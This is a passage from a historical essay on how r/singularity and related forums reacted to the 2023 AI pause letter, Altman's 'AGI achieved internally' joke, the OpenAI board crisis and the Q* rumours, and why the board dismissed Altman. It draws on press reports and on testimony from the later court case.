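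The critics were right that companies would not stop voluntarily. Six months later, Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and organised the letter, told The Guardian that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". Neither Tegmark nor Musk had expected the letter to stop the companies. Musk told a conference in Paris in June that he had wanted to say "I think we should pause" for the record, Fortune (2023) reported. No government imposed a pause, so nobody learned whether companies would have obeyed one, or whether China would have used the time to catch up.

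Musk's part in the letter made people suspicious of it. He had helped found OpenAI and left in 2018. On 9 March 2023, less than three weeks before the letter came out, he registered a new AI company in Nevada, and in April the press reported that he meant it to compete with OpenAI. His foundation was also a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, an essay that accepts many of the risks named in the letter, argues that only OpenAI would have to stop, because the letter set the limit at GPT-4, the strongest model of the time. OpenAI's rivals, several of which employed signatories, could keep improving their own models until they caught up.

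This is a good reason to distrust Musk's motives but a weaker reason to reject a pause. Bengio and Russell were academics with no competing chatbot to sell, and the danger is the same whoever benefits from pointing it out. Setting the limit at GPT-4 is a more serious problem, because it would have helped OpenAI's competitors whatever the signatories intended.

Others worried that a handful of companies would control AI. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open data for training AI, warned that universities, governments and whole countries were coming to depend on a few secretive corporations. It proposed an international, publicly funded supercomputing centre for open-source AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. In the surviving r/singularity thread, the optimist's complaint about "the current corporate piecemeal situation" comes closest to this view, but it is too brief to show what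 they wanted instead.

This worry is compatible with the complaint about rivals, even though a pause that let other companies catch up would have reduced OpenAI's dominance. Few organisations could afford to train a model as good as GPT-4, so a pause could have narrowed OpenAI's lead and still left the field to the same few firms. Continuing without a pause could also have left the field to them, as each new model became more expensive to train.

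### r/Futurology had its doubts too

A hostile reaction to the letter would not have made r/singularity unusual, since doubts about the letter were popular well beyond that forum. According to Know Your Meme, a post about the letter on r/Futurology, a much larger forum about the future in general, received roughly 11,200 upvotes in two days, and a sceptical comment under it received about 4,400. The post's upvotes don't measure support for a pause, because people often upvote news so that others will see it.

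The two forums otherwise differed in their attitudes to AI. In Qi and colleagues' study, comments about it leaned positive on r/singularity and negative on r/Futurology, so people who disliked AI could evidently doubt the letter too.

Some of the letter's critics thought AI was too useful to delay, others thought companies would ignore any pause, and others thought the signatories were exaggerating what AI could do. Emily M. Bender, a professor of computational linguistics, called the letter "dripping with #Aihype", and Reuters reported complaints that the Future of Life Institute put imagined apocalypses ahead of present problems such as racist and sexist bias. The optimist and the pessimist on r/singularity, like Yudkowsky, expected AI to become enormously powerful, and on that question they were all closer to one another than to Bender.

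### Doomers, decels and a rival forum

Members of r/singularity came to call pessimists "doomers" and people who wanted slower development "decels", short for "decelerationists". "Decel" spread in 2023 with effective accelerationism, an online movement whose supporters wanted technology to develop as fast as possible. It probably caught on partly because it sounds like "incel", a common insult online.

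People often used "doomer" and "decel" for the same opponents, but a doomer expects AI to cause a catastrophe, while a decel wants to slow its development. A person can expect catastrophe and still think a pause is useless, or want to slow AI down to protect jobs without believing that it will kill anyone. Using either word for both groups obscures which claim a person is defending and makes it easier to dismiss the claim as a matter of temperament.

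"Doomer" also suggests that a person has given up, which was not quite true of the best-known pessimists. In *Transcript*, a follow-up to Yudkowsky's appearance on the podcast *Bankless*, the host asked him about a remark by someone at his research institute: "We've given up hope, but not the fight." Yudkowsky was soon campaigning for a worldwide ban.

Neither insult appears in the surviving exchange about the letter. The pessimist wished that people would abandon both optimism and pessimism, and the optimist said the question was about weighing probable results. They were fairly rude to each other, but they still answered each other's arguments at least some of the time. One exchange can't show when the labels became common on r/singularity, or whether they made its arguments worse.

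Opinion on the forum seems to have changed later. In a LessWrong comment, Convolutions was pleased that r/singularity had become much more "safety-pilled", meaning convinced that AI safety matters, than six months earlier. Some enthusiasts thought the forum had become too sceptical, so they founded r/accelerate as a more favourable alternative, with a rule against "decels", people who want to slow AI development.

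These two judgements may describe different changes. People who worry about AI safety usually expect AI to become very powerful, while a sceptic may think that it won't. Either change could also have happened without longstanding members changing their minds. There were so many newcomers that those who had never shared the old enthusiasm could have altered the mood just by joining in.

r/accelerate had about 31,000 members in January 2026, fewer than one for every hundred on r/singularity. Excluding decels did not spare its moderators from having to deal with enthusiasts as well. In 2025 they banned a number of users who seemed to have developed delusions through their conversations with chatbots.

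## Altman's AGI joke and the OpenAI board crisis, September to November 2023

On 26 September 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on r/singularity that AGI "has been achieved internally". He soon edited the comment to say that he was joking. On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed him, giving only a vague reason. Within a week journalists were asking whether the company had made an alarming discovery after all.

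### How the rumour reached Altman

Altman was repeating a sentence posted on 18 September by Jimmy Apples, an anonymous X account that shared rumours about AI companies. Most people who saw the post didn't believe it, according to *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, an essay published later that month in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The account was then deactivated, and someone started a thread about it on r/singularity, where Altman posted his comment. It was his first Reddit comment in seven years, as Cheung (2023) noted in *Sam Altman teases AGI*.

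In his edit, quoted by DailyAI, Altman wrote that he was "just memeing", that readers had "no chill", and that a real announcement of AGI would not come in a Reddit comment. Anyone who had followed the thread could see that he was quoting the leaker, but this was harder to tell from the original sentence alone.

Many people on Reddit and X accused Altman of trolling, DailyAI reported. Will Depue, an OpenAI researcher, joined in by posting an AI-generated picture of the company's offices overflowing with paperclips. (In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips kills everyone for raw material.) Cheung pointed out that news broke a couple of hours after the comment that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of up to $90 billion, and asked whether this was a coincidence. It probably was, because investors on that scale can ask to see the technology,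 and they would have learned little from a joke that Altman withdrew almost at once.

Searches have not found a copy of the thread, and the press reports don't quote other members' replies, so it isn't known how many people on r/singularity took Altman seriously, even briefly.

### Whether the leaker knew anything

People who believed Jimmy Apples pointed to the account's record. It had predicted GPT-4's release date, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, and had mentioned Gobi, an unreleased OpenAI model, months before the news site The Information reported on it. Jorterder (2023) concluded in a LessWrong post, *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally*, that the leaker was a credible insider. Readers voted the post down to −6 and the same user's call for volunteers, *Investigating the rumors of OpenAI achieving AGI*, down to −4.

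A commenter called Person gave two reasons to doubt Jimmy Apples. Jimmy Apples deleted old posts every few months, so much of the evidence for the successful predictions came from third parties. Person also suspected a trick that sports fans use on Twitter, where they post a dozen different scores before a match and delete the wrong ones afterwards, so that they appear to have known the result. An account that names enough release dates can look like an insider in the same way.

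At least one of the leaker's reported claims was absurd. According to that claim, OpenAI finished GPT-5 in October 2022, before it released ChatGPT, and GPT-5 had 125 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That is about 700 times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion.

The mention of Gobi is harder to explain as luck, because a code name is unlikely to be guessed even in a dozen tries. If Jimmy Apples did mention it first, the account probably had a source. But a source could learn a code name or a launch date from office gossip. To know that a system was AGI, the source would have needed to know what it could do and to have a definition of AGI that others would accept.

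Another commenter, bohaska, asked how anyone could verify such a claim. An essay in The Algorithmic Bridge raised the same concern, arguing that OpenAI had become so secretive that outside researchers probably couldn't test a claim of AGI, and the public would have to decide whether to believe the company. The essay proposed forecasting when an influential person with strong evidence would first claim AGI, instead of when AGI would arrive. Such a forecast would be easier to score than the ones members of r/singularity had been making, but it would depend heavily on how eager company leaders were to make the claim.

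### Five days in November

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and three senior researchers quit. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, briefly took over.

Over the next few days, members of another futurist forum, FutureTimeline, posted press reports of the events as they came out. According to the reports in Cyber_Rebel and weatheriscool's thread *OpenAI News & Discussions*, the chief scientist and board member Ilya Sutskever told staff on Sunday night that Altman would not return. Dozens of them resigned. The board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive, and around midnight Microsoft announced that it had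 hired Altman and Brockman.

On Monday, 490 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever was one of them, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The number threatening to leave later passed 700, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Researchers Warned Board of AI Breakthrough Ahead of CEO Ouster*. Altman was back by late Tuesday, 21 November.

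### What people thought had happened

Searches have found no r/singularity thread from those five days, although the forum had well over a million members by then. It is therefore unclear which explanation most members favoured, whom they sided with, or how optimists and pessimists differed. One anonymous Reddit user, who claimed to be close to the events, wrote that Altman had rushed products out without enough safety review and that his plan for a store selling custom chatbots had "crossed a line". The surviving copy of the comment doesn't show which subreddit it came from.

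People elsewhere had three main explanations. Some thought the crisis was about safety. The programmer Willison (2023), in *20th November 2023*, thought this theory was strongly supported by reporting in The Atlantic that one side of the company wanted to sell products quickly and the other wanted to move cautiously towards AGI. Others saw a struggle for control. Gwern (2023), in *November 2023 Gwern.net newsletter with links on TODO*, collected reports that Altman had tried to remove a director and gain a majority on the board. Some suspected a breakthrough. *My current speculation as to what is happening at OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took Altman's recent remarks as a sign that the company had made an advance as important as the transformer.

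Two members of FutureTimeline agreed that Altman was removed over safety but took opposite sides. Cyber_Rebel called "safetyism" the greatest threat to progress and doubted that GPT-5 would ever come out. firestar464 supported the board, believing it had sacked Altman for wanting to make money from AGI. But Shear also planned to sell the models, so firestar464 saw little difference between the two men, except that Shear was "a doomer". Shear said he had checked before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

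By Monday Cyber_Rebel thought that AGI, "or something close to it", wasn't much of a conspiracy theory compared with how irrational everything else had been. Others there joked that an AI had planned the crisis to save itself, or that Jimmy Apples was the AGI. These comments don't represent opinion on r/singularity, which was a different forum with different members.

### Q*

The breakthrough theory got much more attention on 22 November, when Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. According to Hetzner (2023) in Fortune, the story came from two anonymous sources, who described the letter as one item in a longer list of grievances behind the dismissal.

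The discovery was an algorithm called Q*, pronounced "Q-star". According to The Decoder, it could solve grade-school maths problems that weren't in its training data. Some researchers thought this might be an early sign of more general reasoning, which language models still lacked.

Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the researchers' concerns had not led to Altman's dismissal. The company had already agreed to take him back by then, so its denial is weak evidence. But two people familiar with Q* also told The Atlantic they doubted the breakthrough was big enough to frighten anyone. Altman declined to discuss what he called "that unfortunate leak", which more or less confirmed that the project existed.

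The Decoder suggested that the leaker Jimmy Apples might have meant Q* in the September post. The day before the board dismissed him, Altman said that he had been present for four great advances in OpenAI's history, the latest in the last few weeks. The dates don't fit very well, because the post was two months old by then. Altman had also said in early November that language models needed "another breakthrough" to reach AGI.

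About eight hours after the first press report on Q*, someone posted a supposed internal letter on the anonymous message board 4chan. According to the letter, Q* had broken AES-192, a strong and widely used kind of encryption. Members of r/singularity discussed the letter in several threads, and one of them wrote a basic explanation of what was wrong with it. An amateur investigator who was inclined to believe the letter called this explanation the best argument against it they could find. They later decided that the letter was probably fake, mainly because of another r/singularity thread.

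The investigator had earlier made an easy mistake, judging a hoax unlikely without comparing it with the chance that the letter was real. The letter referred to an obscure student project at the US National Security Agency and seemed too expert for a prank. The investigator put the chance that an expert would want to write such a hoax at 10%, and the chance that they could do it so well in eight hours at another 10%, which makes 1% together. But the chance that OpenAI had secretly broken strong encryption and that an insider then chose to reveal it on 4chan was surely much lower. A great many people write hoaxes, so now and then one will be good.

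Q* is now generally understood to have been early work towards reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. In September 2024 the company released o1, the first model to come out of this work. OpenAI's Noam Brown later said that o1 represented "a new scaling paradigm", meaning a new way to get better results from more computing power. The people who thought Q* mattered were right, but o1 wasn't AGI, and OpenAI sold it to the public within a year of the supposed warning.

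### Why the board dismissed Altman

Later evidence suggests that the board dismissed Altman because it distrusted him. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for OpenAI, which announced the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary, and the conclusion suited the company, so the review would be weak evidence on its own.

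But people who had opposed Altman gave a similar account under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever had sent a 52-page memo to three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he confirmed in his October 2025 deposition that this had been his view (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). At the trial in May 2026, Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). Murati complained that he told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

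Altman spoke of misunderstandings and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. This dispute is about how he behaved. If a frightening discovery had driven the directors' decision, they would have had good reason to mention it, because it would have made the decision look far more responsible.

Safety did play a part in the crisis. The journalist Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former employees for her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which quotes an article adapted from the book, the directors had found that Altman was not open with them about several matters, including a breach of the company's rules for checking models before release. Sutskever told them he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI".

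Shear could therefore be right that no specific safety dispute caused the dismissal, and Willison right that safety mattered. People who expect AGI soon have much more reason to care whether they can believe the person in charge of building it. The struggle over board seats also fits this explanation, since directors who distrusted Altman would not have wanted him to choose their colleagues. The later evidence doesn't support the claims that OpenAI already had AGI or that Q* was the main reason for the dismissal.

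### "Feel the AGI"

Sutskever is also reportedly the source of the slogan "feel the AGI". MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* repeats the story that he led chants of it at team meetings. The Atlantic had already described such a chant in its article on the crisis, so the phrase was public by 19 November 2023.

Sutskever seems to have been serious. In the summer of 2023 he told colleagues that OpenAI would "definitely" build a bunker before it released AGI and that entering it would be optional, according to Al-Sibai's article on Hao's reporting, *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”*. Two other people present confirmed that he had mentioned a bunker. One researcher told Hao that Sutskever was among those who believed AGI would bring about "literally, a rapture".

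Searches have found no dated early use of the phrase on r/singularity, so it isn't clear when members took it up or whether they meant it sincerely, ironically or both. Some people elsewhere did use it sincerely. The LessWrong user who asked *What is the best / most proper definition of “Feeling the AGI” there is?* applied it to friends who had realised where AI was heading. One person replied that someone who imagined only a better chatbot and some lost call-centre jobs was not yet feeling it.

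### The next rumours

In January 2025 a similar rumour spread on X, where OpenAI employees had been posting excited hints about their new reasoning models. Gwern, a widely read writer on AI, suggested that the company might be close to models that could automate AI research, and some fans decided that it had already built AGI. On 20 January Altman wrote that it had not, and asked them to cut their expectations "100x", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*. Altman had helped to raise those expectations earlier that month by writing that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

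A company can gain from such rumours even when they are false. In 2023 Tech Policy Press called the speculation about a breakthrough "a marketing boost" for OpenAI, because it made the company's products seem powerful and frightening. That doesn't mean OpenAI planned the rumours, since fans could produce them from very little. In August 2026 an employee's post about Codex, the company's programming tool, prompted so much guessing about the next model that some people tried to work out its release date by numerology, according to Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026).

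The Algorithmic Bridge had expected Altman to claim AGI in earnest "any day now". More than a year later he was still denying it. By July 2026 he had gone further, saying on the podcast *Relentless* that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).
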